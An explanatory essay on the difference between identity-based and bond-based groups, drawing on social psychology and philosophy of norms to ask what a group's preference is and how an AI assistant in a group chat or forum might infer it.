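# What counts as a community's preference: groups held together by shared identity and groups held together by personal ties

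## What are the two kinds of group, and what could their preference be?

Social psychologists distinguish two kinds of group. Members of an identity-based group feel attached mainly to the group itself, its topic or its purpose, while members of a bond-based group feel attached mainly to one another as individuals. Deborah Prentice, Dale Miller and Jenifer Lightdale drew this distinction in 1994, and the literature uses their terms, common-identity and common-bond groups. The distinction now matters in practice because companies put AI assistants into group chats, where an assistant may have to act on what a whole group wants. Someone then has to decide what counts as the group's preference. At least five different facts could determine it, and they can give different answers in the same group.

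### Attachment to the group, attachment to its members

Ren, Harper and colleagues (2012), in *Building Member Attachment in Online Communities*, illustrate the contrast with two American organisations. Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, may know few fellow members and still identify with its cause. Members of a student fraternity feel attached to it partly because of the friends they have made there. Online, customers used My Starbucks Idea to suggest improvements to the coffee chain's products, but showed few signs of bonding with each other. Girlfriendcircles.com, by contrast, existed to help women find friends nearby.

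Identity-based attachment needs very little contact. According to *Distinguishing Topical and Social Groups Based on Common Identity and Bond Theory* (2013), people who join for a group's theme may never interact directly with another member and may even take part anonymously, while people who join because of particular members may ignore the theme. Newcomers should also find a bond-based group harder to enter, because its members already have strong relationships with each other.

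The two ideas come from different traditions. Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, explains how people come to see themselves as members of a category. In a 1971 experiment, Tajfel and colleagues gave participants who did not know each other an arbitrary label such as "over-estimators", and the label alone produced a sense of group identity. An older view, held by Leon Festinger and others around 1950, treats cohesion as mutual liking. On this view, people who keep meeting and talking come to like each other, and those friendships tie them to the group. Floyd Allport had gone further in 1924, rejecting the group as a unit of analysis because he held that it is only the individuals in it. In 1962 he added that people who all feel drawn to each other thereby feel drawn to the group. If he was right, nobody could be more attached to a group than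 to its members.

Later measurements are evidence against his view. Brewer (2007), in *Social Identity and Close Relationships*, reports a set of studies in which people's anxiety about their groups correlated only 0.46 with their anxiety about close relationships. For avoidance, the correlation was only 0.33. Someone can feel secure in a group and insecure with a partner, or the reverse. These studies measured individuals, so they are more direct evidence for two kinds of attachment than for two kinds of group. Brewer calls close ties personalised, because one friend cannot replace another, and shared membership depersonalised, because it needs only common symbols and an idea of the group as a unit. Brewer also cites research that puts the limit on personal ties at about 15 close ties per person and about 150 for the wider network.

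Most real groups are held together by both shared identity and personal ties, but one is stronger than the other. Contributors to GNOME, which builds a free user interface for Linux, share a purpose, and many also travel to its events to meet old friends. A group's size is a poor guide to which attachment is stronger. *Why do people participate in small online communities?*, a 2021 study, found little friendship in small communities on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums. Participants often said they had no interest in knowing the other individuals, and they dealt with the group as a whole.

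### A forum, a chat and an AI assistant

Consider two invented groups. One is an astronomy forum with 40,000 members, who come for the subject and know most of the others only by username, if at all. The other is a chat of seven friends. The members of each must tell an AI assistant when to summarise their conversations. Under option X it always does so without being asked, under Y it does so only when a member asks, and under Z it never does.

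The seven friends form 21 pairs, and every pair can be a friendship. The forum contains about 800 million pairs. Even if every member had 150 personal ties, all to other members, those ties would cover less than 0.4 per cent of the pairs. The forum may well contain clusters of friends, but personal ties cannot hold the whole forum together.

WhatsApp users already face a version of the question. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with private message summaries* (2025) describes AI summaries as optional and off by default. This comes close to Y, since each user decides alone, but the summaries include other people's words. The EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, points out that if anyone in a chat uses the feature, the text of the chat goes through the servers of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, although Meta claims that it cannot view the messages. The other participants do not learn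 of it, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces private AI message summaries to catch up on chats faster*. WhatsApp also offers something like Z. A user can turn on a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy to stop anyone from summarising a particular chat with AI. According to heise's *Meta is working on chat summaries and more privacy protection for WhatsApp*, this stops that user as well. So one user can summarise a chat, or forbid summaries for everyone in it, without the members having to find out what they want as a group.

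### What members do, what they approve of, and what they think others approve of

A group's preference is different from its norms, though the two are easy to confuse. A norm is a shared standard of behaviour. Descriptive norms are what members usually do, and injunctive norms are what they approve of. Members' beliefs about what the others approve of are distinct from both the group's preference and its norms, and they can be wrong.

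They are central to the account of social norms that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, has worked out. Let R be a rule of behaviour, P a population, and S a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

- **Contingency.** The person knows that R exists and applies in situations of type S.
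- **Conditional preference.** The person prefers to follow R in S, provided that she believes enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and believes enough others expect her to follow it (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that the others may punish or reward them.

People follow the norm when enough of those who meet these conditions also hold the required beliefs, so a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. The share of people who must have the conditional preference for a norm to exist also varies. Bicchieri would expect practically every member of a small group to have it, but a much smaller share can be enough for a new or unimportant norm. She uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than the psychologists do, only for things like fashions, where people want to do as others do and lose nothing by it.

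A forum might have a rule that members read a thread before asking a question in it. Each member saves time by skipping the reading, but everyone is worse off if all skip it. Bicchieri models this kind of situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player who cares only about those payoffs defects whatever the other does. A norm-follower ranks mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second, so her best move depends on what she expects the other player to do. On the forum, she will read the thread if she thinks the others do. Her behaviour therefore reflects her expectations as well as her tastes, and her answer if someone asks what she prefers probably does too.

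Those expectations can be badly wrong. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. In Bicchieri's other example, many women who wear a veil may dislike it and may not think that anyone ought to wear it. But each sees the others wearing it, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and concludes that they expect her to wear it too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which people behave alike in public while each believes that she alone has doubts. An observer who counted veils would learn the descriptive norm but misjudge what the women themselves want.

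### Five meanings of "the community prefers X"

Perhaps the most natural reading of a group's preference is a **summary of private preferences**. A private preference is what a member wants when no other member is watching or influencing the answer, and the summary might be a majority, an average or the full spread of answers. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, uses the term "summative" for the parallel view that a group believes something if most of its members do. Such a summary need not match anything the group visibly does. Suppose the seven friends meet in the same bar every Friday, and each would rather go somewhere else but thinks the others like the bar. The summary of their private preferences is "somewhere else", even though they keep meeting at the bar.

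When people say what "we" like, they often have in mind a **prototype**, the members' shared picture of the typical or ideal member, which may resemble few of them. Members of the astronomy forum might picture a proper amateur astronomer as someone who grinds her own mirrors and spends winter nights at the eyepiece, while most of them own binoculars and a phone app. If asked what equipment the forum wants to read about, they could sincerely describe what that astronomer would want, even though a count of their own wishes would give a different result. Seven friends have less use for such a picture, since each can think of the other six by name. That is an inference from Brewer's contrast between personalised and depersonalised ties, and a close-knit group can still have an idea of what "one of us" is like.

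An **accepted practice** is what a group tolerates, rewards or repeats, whether or not anyone asked the members about it. It can conflict with both members' private convictions and the written rules. Bicchieri describes a society where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. The absence of a practice is also hard to interpret. When a norm forbids something, there is usually no behavior to observe, so only people's beliefs and expectations can show whether a prohibition explains the absence. If nobody has ever posted an AI summary in the forum, members may disapprove of them, or nobody may have thought of making one.

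A group also has **enforced rules** against the things its moderators and members punish, remove or correct. The sanctions may be formal, such as a ban, or informal. Bicchieri lists gossip, open censure and ostracism, and notes that groups may not enforce some norms at all. Enforcement is evidence mainly about the people who enforce. Suppose the forum's moderators delete blurry phone pictures of the Moon because these fill up the front page, though most members rather enjoy them. The rule is real, but it does not come from the members' wishes. WhatsApp's privacy setting produces a similar gap in a small group. If one of the seven friends turned it on, the software would enforce Z in their chat, whatever the other six thought.

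The remaining meaning, a **joint decision**, is a position that members have settled together and hold each other to. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts from the personal decision. Someone who has decided to have lunch at a certain café makes a mistake if she absent-mindedly walks the other way, but she can drop the plan whenever she likes because she made it alone. To form a joint commitment, two or more people must each openly express readiness to enter it with the others, and all must know that everyone has done so. An exchange like "Shall we dance?" and "Yes! Let's" is enough. After that, no one can cancel the commitment alone unless the parties have some special understanding. Each has the standing to demand that the others keep to it and to rebuke anyone who does not.

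The members' private wishes need not have changed. Gilbert's *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice* (2001) gives the example of someone whose ideal walk would follow rougher paths than "we prefer as a family", and adds that one can imagine every member of a family preferring something other than what the family prefers. Her later paper, *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, also allows that people who act together may have personal goals contrary to the collective one. Polling the family would not reveal its preference, and neither would looking for written rules, since families seldom write such things down. Observing the family's walks for years might reveal the preference, but an observer could not tell from the walks alone whether the family had settled on it or just had a habit that any member could drop without explanation.

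Some social theorists resist the idea of joint commitment for roughly Allport's reason. It goes beyond the intentions and beliefs of individuals, and they don't want to assume anything more unless they have to. Gilbert replies that they do have to, because even a trivial agreement gives the parties standing to make demands on each other, and joint commitment is the most plausible source of that standing. This reply is most persuasive when people have actually agreed on something. Gilbert extends the idea well beyond agreements, to social conventions and to collective beliefs and emotions, where an outsider has less evidence of a joint commitment.

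Even the narrow version matters for groups of very different sizes. Seven friends can meet Gilbert's conditions in a few messages, but forty thousand people cannot practically all declare their readiness to each other. Gilbert does allow another way to make a joint commitment. When Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he says "Okay!", they have jointly committed themselves to his choice. A forum could do something similar by accepting a voting procedure or an elected council. It is doubtful, though, that a member who signed up years ago and never read the rules has accepted any such arrangement.

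### Why an assistant for a group needs to know which one

Developers have mostly built language models to serve one person at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this to training. The usual data format has a single "user" role, so when several people write, the software packs their messages into one block under that role. Training on human feedback then typically reduces preferences to a single score. This does little harm with one user, but with several, the model has no built-in representation of who wants what and no rule for settling a conflict. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may then favour whoever writes most assertively or whichever role appears most often. In a forum, that would let the most insistent posters decide.

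Yang and colleagues treat the problem as choosing an action *a*. Each user *i* has a utility *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*), which measures how well the action serves that user, and a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* of zero or more. The assistant should choose, from a set *F* of permitted actions, the one that maximises the weighted sum ∑ *w<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*). In their tests of 26 models, conflict between users made nearly all of them less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62. The tests used office scenarios with simulated staff and an answer key, in which a chief executive outranks an engineer and the correct priorities are fixed in advance. The forum and the chat have no such ranking. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work, and their results show only that models have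 trouble even when the priorities are already settled.

For a time, OpenAI left one such judgement to the model. *Group chats in ChatGPT* explained that when several people shared a chat with ChatGPT, the model followed the conversation and decided when to respond and when to stay quiet. This is close to inferring accepted practice from the members' behaviour. The feature was a pilot, and OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* announced that users could not create or join new group chats from 9 July 2026. The company's stated reason was to simplify the product, so the retirement is little evidence of whether the model judged well.

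The five meanings affect the formula differently, although this mapping is an inference that Yang and colleagues do not draw. A summary of private preferences provides a utility for each member but leaves the weights open. A prototype replaces the whole sum with the utility of a single imagined member. Accepted practice provides only a record of past behaviour from which to guess the utilities. Enforced rules and joint decisions both shrink the set *F* of permitted actions. Moderators can enlarge it again by repealing their own rule, whereas undoing a joint decision normally takes all the parties. Suppose the seven friends had agreed on Z, and one of them then privately asked the assistant for a summary of the past week. An assistant that only adds up preferences would count this as one more preference, but under the agreement the other six would be entitled to object.

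## How can one tell which kind a group is?

A system that treats identity-based and bond-based groups differently has to work out which kind each group is. Researchers have asked members how attached they feel. Where they could not ask, they have looked at who replies to whom, how wide a range of topics members discuss and how many people take part. Questionnaires come closest to measuring attachment. The other signs are easier to collect, but most have not been tested against what members feel.

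### Asking members

Prentice, Miller and Lightdale tested their distinction in two studies of students. The first covered members of university eating clubs, where students eat together. Some clubs selected their members and some did not. The second covered a varied sample of campus groups. In both studies, people in identity-based groups were more attached to the group than to its members, while people in bond-based groups were at least as attached to the members as to the group.

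The two kinds therefore differ in the gap between two scores, since members of either kind may feel strongly about their group. The result for identity-based groups also counts against Allport's view, and it comes from comparing groups, unlike the correlations Brewer reports.

In the second study, attachment to the group was also more closely related to members' opinions of one another in bond-based groups than in identity-based groups. Someone who comes to dislike two or three people in a group of friends will probably feel less attached to the group as well, but a birdwatcher can remain devoted to her club even if she finds half its members tiresome.

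Kai Sassenberg (2002), in *Common Bond and Common Identity Groups on the Internet*, found the same pattern in online chat channels. People in off-topic channels, where members just talked to each other, were more attached to the other members than people in on-topic channels, which had a shared interest. People in on-topic channels were more attached to the channel as a whole.

Liking the other members may also mean something different in off-topic and on-topic channels. An off-topic channel consists of little besides its people, so a user who likes them will probably identify with the channel too. In an on-topic channel, identification may depend more on seeing the others as more or less interchangeable fellow enthusiasts. A user who has favourites there is paying attention to individuals and could be coming for them rather than the subject.

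### Who answers whom, and about what

An AI system will often have a group's messages but no questionnaire answers from its members. In *Distinguishing Topical and Social Groups Based on Common Identity and Bond Theory*, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds of group apart using such records from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users had created about 500,000 groups by the end of 2008. The theory predicts that members of bond-based groups respond to each other and talk about many things, while members of identity-based groups keep to the group's theme and often do not reply to each other directly.

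To measure reciprocity, draw an arrow from one member to another whenever the first comments on the second's photos. Let *E<sub>rec</sub>* be the number of arrows inside the group that have a matching arrow back, and *E<sub>non</sub>* the number that do not. Then

*r* = (*E<sub>rec</sub>*/2) / (*E<sub>rec</sub>*/2 + *E<sub>non</sub>*).

Because of the halving, each mutual pair counts once, so *r* is the share of connected pairs in which the attention is mutual. If all 21 pairs among the seven friends comment on each other's pictures, *r* is 1. If 1,000 pairs of forum members are connected and 150 of those pairs are mutual, *r* is 0.15. The researchers then compared each group's *r* with the average for all groups and with its members' reciprocity towards outsiders.

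They measured the spread of a group's topics by entropy, *H* = −∑ *p*(*t*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) is the share of the group's photo tags that are tag *t*. If a group uses four tags equally often, its entropy is 2. If one tag makes up 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.24. Because entropy tends to rise with the number of tags, they divided each group's entropy by the average for groups with the same number of tags.

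Human readers labelled 565 of the groups as social (bond-based) or topical (identity-based). A group called "Airlines Austrian" was easy to label as topical because its photographs and comments were about aircraft. "Camp Baby 2008" was harder because it had a clear theme, a two-day event for young mothers, but its members wrote to each other by name about experiences they had shared.

The measures mostly worked as predicted. Social groups had more reciprocal comments and a wider spread of topics. Contact lists did not help, probably because people added strangers to follow their pictures. The spread of topics worked better when measured on photos that members had commented on or marked as favourites than on everything they had posted to the group. Of the groups, 48 per cent were social, and a classifier that combined the measures agreed with the human labels in about 80 per cent of cases.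 Accuracy was close to 95 per cent for the clearest groups and fell below 60 per cent for those in the middle, where the human readers also disagreed more often.

These figures depend partly on the theory. Readers had instructions to treat personal comments as a sign of a social group and consistent tags as a sign of a topical one, and the classifier then used measures of comments and tags. Its success shows that software can reproduce the judgments of readers who apply the theory, but not that members felt the corresponding attachment, because nobody asked them. The method is also untested on quiet groups, because Grabowicz and colleagues left out groups with 100 or fewer internal comments.

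### Size

The number of members is the easiest sign to check. People can keep up only a limited number of personal ties, so groups held together by those ties will probably be smaller. On Flickr, the social groups had 35 members on average, while the topical ones had 172.

In *Community Structure in Large Networks*, Leskovec, Lang and colleagues (2008) put the change from groups based on bonds to groups based on identity near 100 members. They examined more than 100 large networks, including social networks and web graphs, and looked for the best-separated cluster of each size. They measured separation by conductance, which is roughly the number of links that cross a cluster's boundary divided by the number inside it, so a lower score means better separation. The best scores improved up to about 100 nodes, and beyond that the clusters gradually blended into the rest of the network. They connect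 this pattern with that change and with the limit on the size of a well-functioning community.

However, conductance measures how separate a group is from everyone else, and friends need not be separate. Suppose each of the seven friends has 20 other friends outside the chat. The group then has 21 links inside it and 140 across its boundary, so it scores poorly even though all seven are friends with one another. Most of the best clusters that Leskovec and colleagues found were joined to the rest of their network by a single link. Few circles of friends are that isolated, so the figure of 100 is weak evidence about the size at which personal ties stop holding a group together.

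*Why do people participate in small online communities?* also provides direct evidence that small groups can be identity-based. Sohyeon Hwang and Jeremy Foote interviewed 20 people recruited through ten small subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), each of which had between 5 and 240 contributors in March 2020. Participants enjoyed personal stories and photographs without caring much who had posted them, and several said that they did not look at usernames. Some added that a user whom everyone on Reddit recognises is probably known for something bad.

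The one real exception was a subreddit for a group of friends, many of whom had met through their city's subreddit. Another of the ten subreddits was for fans of a disbanded band, who were attached to the music and to the forum as a place to discuss it. Both had about 50 contributors that month, so one could not have told them apart by counting contributors.

Hwang and Foote acknowledge that Reddit's use of pseudonyms may keep users from becoming close, so small groups elsewhere may contain more friendships. They also count only contributors, and a subreddit with 50 contributors can have thousands of subscribers. With a threshold of 100 people, the same forum could fall on either side, depending on whether one counts contributors or subscribers.

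Kraut, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a larger sample in *What Makes People Feel Close to Online Groups?*, surveying 10,567 members of 6,458 Facebook groups, which coders had sorted by name and description. Groups of friends and family had a median of 24 members, compared with 215 for other groups. Groups about a topic had a median of 373, compared with 158 for the rest. But size was only weakly correlated with group type (−0.20 for friends and family, 0.22 for topical groups), so it accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the coders' ratings. Better labels might have strengthened the correlation.

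A group of 40,000 seems too large to be bond-based, but a group of 50 does not necessarily consist of friends. The members' other connections are more informative than size. On average, 13 per cent of a member's ten closest Facebook friends belonged to the same friends-and-family group, compared with 3 per cent for other groups. Facebook estimated closeness from data such as private messages and profile views, which an assistant in a chat would not normally see and arguably should not.

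### Producing each attachment by design

These comparisons involve groups that already differed in many ways. Ren and colleagues instead tried to produce both kinds of attachment on one site, the film recommender MovieLens. In a six-month experiment in 2007, they randomly assigned 4,818 users to the old site, a version with identity features or a version with bond features.

They put all users into ten "movie groups" with animal names, matched by taste in films. The identity features gave each group a profile page with an icon and a list of its favourite films, ranked it against the other nine, and filled the front page mostly with news of the user's own group. The bond features gave individuals profile pages, compared the reader's ratings with the page owner's, and repeatedly showed each user the same few people. At the end, some users rated their attachment on five-point scales.

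| Average per user | Old site | Identity features | Bond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in six months | 4.96 | 7.15 | 5.52 |
| Attachment to own movie group | 1.69 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Attachment to a frequently seen member | 2.08 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| Attachment to MovieLens | 3.91 | 4.19 | 3.95 |

Identity features raised visits by 44 per cent and increased all three kinds of attachment. Bond features raised visits by 11 per cent and increased attachment to the movie group, but had no reliable effect on attachment to a particular member, which they were mainly meant to increase. The attachment scores come from 280 people, about 14 per cent of those who received the survey, and these respondents had visited more often than the people who did not reply.

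The bond features may have done worse because few people used them. About 70 per cent of users in the identity version looked at a group profile, while 35 per cent of those in the bond version looked at an individual one, and only 20 people in the bond version left any comments. In a follow-up laboratory experiment with 56 people, Ren and colleagues had everyone try the features they were given. Attachment to a frequently seen member was 2.36 with the old site, 3.16 with identity features and 3.29 with bond features. These participants spent about an hour on the task and had to imagine having used the site for six months, so their answers are only suggestive. Still, the two experiments fit the view that bonds are harder to start on a site people visit for films, rather than weaker once people engage.

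Frequent visits are weak evidence of which kind of attachment a group's members have, because both sets of features in the field experiment increased visits. A designer can also create a group's name, icon and rivalries. Users in the experiment had not chosen groups such as the "Tigers", yet they came to feel some attachment to them within months.

Helping behaviour was no better a sign of which kind a group is. Ren and colleagues expected users with identity features to rate more films for the benefit of their group, and users with bond features to rate more for individuals. They found a small difference in the opposite direction but drew no strong conclusion from it.

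### Departures, newcomers and changes of subject

In *Applying Common Identity and Bond Theory to Design of Online Communities*, Yuqing Ren, Robert Kraut and Sara Kiesler (2007) predicted that turnover would affect the two kinds of group differently. When someone leaves a bond-based group, her friends lose part of their reason to stay, so one departure should lead to others. An identity-based group should survive the replacement of most of its members. According to *Affective commitment*, a set of lecture notes on a later book about online communities, identity-based commitment likewise keeps people in a group despite turnover.

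The MovieLens experiment is little help in testing this. Neither set of features changed how long people stayed active, but the experiment did not track what happened after a friend left. A system with membership records could check whether people who had talked to each other a great deal tend to leave within a few weeks of one another.

The evidence on the prediction that newcomers find bond-based groups harder to enter is indirect. A member of a small subreddit about fibre arts told Hwang and Foote that he tried to be encouraging when newcomers posted repetitive questions, partly because there were so few posts a day. On MovieLens, bond features raised newcomers' visits from 5.0 to 6.0 and lowered those of established users from 4.8 to 4.2. This is better evidence that people resent a change in a group's purpose than it is against the prediction, because the established users had come for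 film recommendations and the newcomers had no tight circle of friends to break into.

The evidence gives less support to the prediction that changes of subject are welcome among friends but a nuisance in a group that exists for its topic. Kraut and colleagues found that members felt closer to groups whose posts covered more topics, mainly in topical groups. The effect was small, and their software identified topics by their similarity to the ones administrators used to describe their groups, so it may have counted variety within a subject, such as posts on both telescopes and eclipses, and missed real digressions. Even so, an assistant should not assume that members of a topical group want every conversation kept to the topic.

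### One scale or two dimensions?

Attachment to a group and attachment to its members can rise together, so identity and bond are not simply opposite ends of one line. On MovieLens, attachment to the movie group and attachment to a frequently seen member were positively correlated, at 0.42 among users with identity features and 0.69 among those with bond features. Each set of features also raised attachment to the movie group, and identity features raised attachment to individuals as well. The contrast between Sassenberg's two kinds of channel does fit a single line, on which stronger attachment to the members would go with weaker attachment to the group.

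A harder objection is that there may be nothing to measure except how much people like the group. Kraut and colleagues asked three questions each about satisfaction, attachment to members and attachment to the group as a whole. A statistical model with three separate factors fitted the answers well, but the factors had an average correlation of 0.90, and the researchers combined all nine answers into one score. Two factors with that correlation share about 81 per cent of their variance. A questionnaire that behaves like this will mostly measure how much people care about the group, rather than whether they are attached to its members or to the group as a whole.

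However, general liking cannot explain Sassenberg's results. It would make one kind of channel score higher on both questions, but off-topic channels scored higher on attachment to the members and lower on attachment to the channel. The best reading is that the two attachments are separate but usually rise together. Ren and colleagues suggest that the combination of strong bonds and a weak group identity is uncommon.

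A classifier would then need both scores. Subtracting attachment to members from attachment to the group gives 0.54 for MovieLens users with identity features and −0.11 for those with bond features, as expected. But it gives −0.39 for users of the old site, which would make them the most bond-based of all. They were barely attached to the group or its members, and the old site had not shown them their movie group. In the laboratory, the difference was 0.40 after identity features and 0.53 after bond features, so it would not have identified the condition. The difference is informative when at least one attachment is strong, preferably with other groups' answers to the same questions for comparison.

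### Mixed groups

If the dimensions are separate, a group can be high on both, though many theorists have expected each kind of attachment to weaken the other. Farzan, Dabbish and colleagues tested this in *Increasing Commitment to Online Communities by Designing for Social Presence* (2011), using a version of Tetris on Facebook. Players saw the scores of individual teammates, the scores of rival teams, both, or only their own past scores. In the first experiment, with 931 players, those who saw only their own past scores averaged 2.41 sessions, while the others averaged 3.74. The combined display did no worse than either display alone.

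A second experiment, with 3,869 players, used separate leader boards for individuals and teams. Players who saw both kinds looked at individuals less than players who saw only individuals, and at teams less than players who saw only teams, although they looked at more boards in total. Farzan and colleagues could not tell whether the two designs were incompatible or the screen was too full. Players who competed with everyone on the site, without teams, played about as much as the rest, so the number of sessions is not a good measure of attachment here. The results suggest that identity and bonds can coexist, though each takes attention from the other.

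Groups are also mixed because their members feel attached to them for different reasons. GroupLens' *your feelings of connecting to a group can predict your future behavior* gives the example of someone who feels connected to a wine-tasting club because his best friend belongs to it. Another member may have come for the wine. MovieLens had a small set of active members who had become friends in its discussion forums, while the large majority just used it to get recommendations.

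An average hides this kind of mixture. Suppose 300 of the astronomy forum's 40,000 members meet regularly to observe together, and rate their attachment to other members at 8 out of 9, while everyone else rates it at 3. The average is 3.04, so the forum looks purely identity-based. If the 300 also write most of the messages, a measure of reciprocity will mainly record their friendships and make the forum look bond-based. Either description would mislead an assistant deciding whose wishes the conversation reflects.

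It would be safer to keep two scores for each member where possible, look for clusters of friends inside the larger group, and leave the group unclassified when the evidence is mixed. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which tested it. The classification would also need updating because members can become friends over time, as in the online chess group cited by Ren and colleagues, where members became friends through playing together.

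### Signs a system could check

| Sign | Points to a bond-based group if | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the group and about its members | Attachment to members is strong and at least equals attachment to the group | The keenest members reply, and people who care about neither produce a meaningless gap |
| Direction of replies | Most connected members answer each other | A few talkative friends dominate the count, and in a group chat it is often unclear who is answering whom |
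| Range of subjects | Members talk to each other about many things | Friends planning a wedding keep to one subject, while a news forum covers everything |
| Number of members | There are a few dozen at most | A small forum of strangers passes for a circle of friends |
| Ties outside the group | Members are also close elsewhere | Checking requires private data, and colleagues may be in constant contact without being friends |
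| Pattern of departures | People who talked to each other leave together | A rival site or the end of a shared course has the same effect |

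## How do norms form in each kind of group?

Members of an identity-based group can infer a norm from what they know about the group, especially what sets it apart from other groups. Friends have less of this knowledge to draw on, so their norms depend more on what particular people say and do. The evidence that people infer norms from a group's identity is mixed for small groups that hold real discussions. The most direct comparison of the two kinds of group comes from two small laboratory experiments.

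### Inferring a norm from what sets the group apart

Self-categorization theory is the main account of how norms form in groups held together by shared identity. John Turner and colleagues developed it in the 1980s from social identity theory. According to Hogg and Reid (2006), social identity theory deals with behaviour between groups, while self-categorization theory deals with the group itself.

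According to *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021), everyone has personal identities and several group identities, and the situation affects which is most prominent. A group identity becomes prominent when the people present differ along group lines in the expected way and the person is ready to think of herself as a member. She then sees herself and her fellow members as more or less interchangeable, which psychologists call depersonalisation. Next, she infers what the group stands for and treats it as a guide to what is true or right, so she may come to hold the view privately rather than just go along with it.

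In an experiment that Spears describes, Lea and colleagues (2007) showed that the norm people move towards depends on which of their identities is most salient. Each group had a British man and woman and a Dutch man and woman. When the groups discussed whether British food is bad, the two nationalities moved apart, each towards its own norm. When they discussed whether there should be more sport on television, the men and the women moved apart instead.

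The norm that a member infers is the group's prototype, and it need not be the average opinion. It is the position that best combines closeness to other members with distance from outsiders. For a position *x*, the meta-contrast ratio measures this:

meta-contrast ratio of *x* = (mean distance of *x* from outsiders) / (mean distance of *x* from the other members).

The position with the highest ratio is the prototype. Suppose five members of the astronomy forum rate how freely an AI assistant should summarise their threads, from 1 (never) to 11 (always, without anyone asking). They answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so their mean is 6. They might compare themselves with a forum that dislikes AI tools, whose members answer 1, 2 and 3, or with a gadget forum, whose members answer 9, 10 and 11.

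| Member's position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the other members | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| Mean distance from outsiders at 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 1.71 | 2.67 | **2.86** | 2.40 |
| Mean distance from outsiders at 9, 10 and 11 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ratio | 2.40 | **2.86** | 2.67 | 1.71 | 0.80 |

The prototype is 7 when members compare their forum with the one that dislikes AI and 5 when they compare it with the gadget forum, although no member has changed her private view. If members had both forums in mind, the prototype would be 6, the same as the mean. *Individuality and Social Influence in Groups* (Postmes, Spears and colleagues, 2005) mentions this possibility for a centrist party that compares itself with parties on its left and right. Under the formula, nearby groups also affect the prototype more than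 distant ones. On a longer scale, the prototype would return to 6 if the outsiders' mean were more than 6 points from the members' mean.

An assistant that asked members what "the forum" wants might therefore hear 7 one month and 5 another, even if a private poll gave 6 both times. This inference from the formula assumes that members do something like the calculation in their heads.

Some members follow the prototype more closely than others. Spears cites a recycling study by White and colleagues in which the group's norms predicted the behavior of people who identified strongly with the group, while their sense of what society in general approves of did not predict it. But strong identifiers can also be the ones who refuse to follow a norm when they think it harms the group.

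### Does the prototype explain group polarisation?

When most people in a group already lean one way on a question, they often lean further that way after discussing it. Psychologists call this group polarisation. The early studies used choice dilemmas, in which a group advises an imaginary person on how much risk to take.

Self-categorization theorists explain polarisation as conformity to the group's prototype. A group that leans towards risk contrasts itself, at least implicitly, with more cautious people, so its prototype is riskier than its average. Members move towards the prototype as they talk. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, derived the more distinctive prediction that a group confronted by risk-taking outsiders should shift towards caution.

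Other explanations don't depend on outsiders. Members may hear new arguments for the side they already favour, or they may compare themselves with one another and adjust. Brauer et al. (1995) thought that repetition might also contribute, because their earlier work had found that people who repeatedly express an attitude come to hold it more extremely. None of these explains every case. For instance, groups can polarise without exchanging any arguments, which counts against the view that new arguments cause polarisation.

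The evidence for the prototype account is also mixed. Postmes and Spears, in *Refining the cognitive redefinition of the group*, found that most of its support came from studies that drew attention to an outgroup, as Hogg and colleagues did. Tests in ordinary small-group discussions did not reliably produce polarisation. Some of the theory's supporters replied that strangers in a laboratory are unlikely to feel much like a group. But Postmes and Spears point out that most of the experiments that did find polarisation used similar strangers.

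Krizan and Baron (2006), in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*, had people discuss choice dilemmas and told only some of them where an outgroup stood. This made no difference to how far the groups polarised. Participants also gave little thought to outgroups spontaneously. These results are strong evidence against the idea that every polarised discussion involves an implicit outgroup. They are weaker evidence about a forum with a well-known rival, because few groups define themselves by the advice they would give an imaginary stranger, which is what choice dilemmas ask for. The worked example is most plausible where members have a particular rival in mind and the two groups differ on the question.

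### How people who know one another settle on a norm

Most theories of influence in small groups focus on interactions between individuals. Members may give way to people they like or depend on for help and company, or they may find each other's arguments convincing. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard separated two kinds of influence that are easy to confuse in practice. Informational influence changes what someone believes, while normative influence leads someone to go along with others to win their approval.

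Suppose the seven friends answer the same question about AI summaries with 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Their mean is also 6. If the other six each move halfway towards the friend at 8, the mean becomes 7. If everyone else moves halfway towards the friend at 4 instead, it becomes 5. The forum's prototype took the same two values, but the friends' result depends on who is persuasive, and outsiders play no part. After the move towards 8, a private poll would also give 7 if the friend at 8 had convinced the others, but it would still give 6 if they only wanted to keep the peace.

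Research on social networks fits this picture. In a study of students by Zingora and colleagues, attitudes towards other groups spread through personal ties, and popular students were more influential. Spears, who reviews the study, objects that tracing how influence spreads does not explain why people yield to it.

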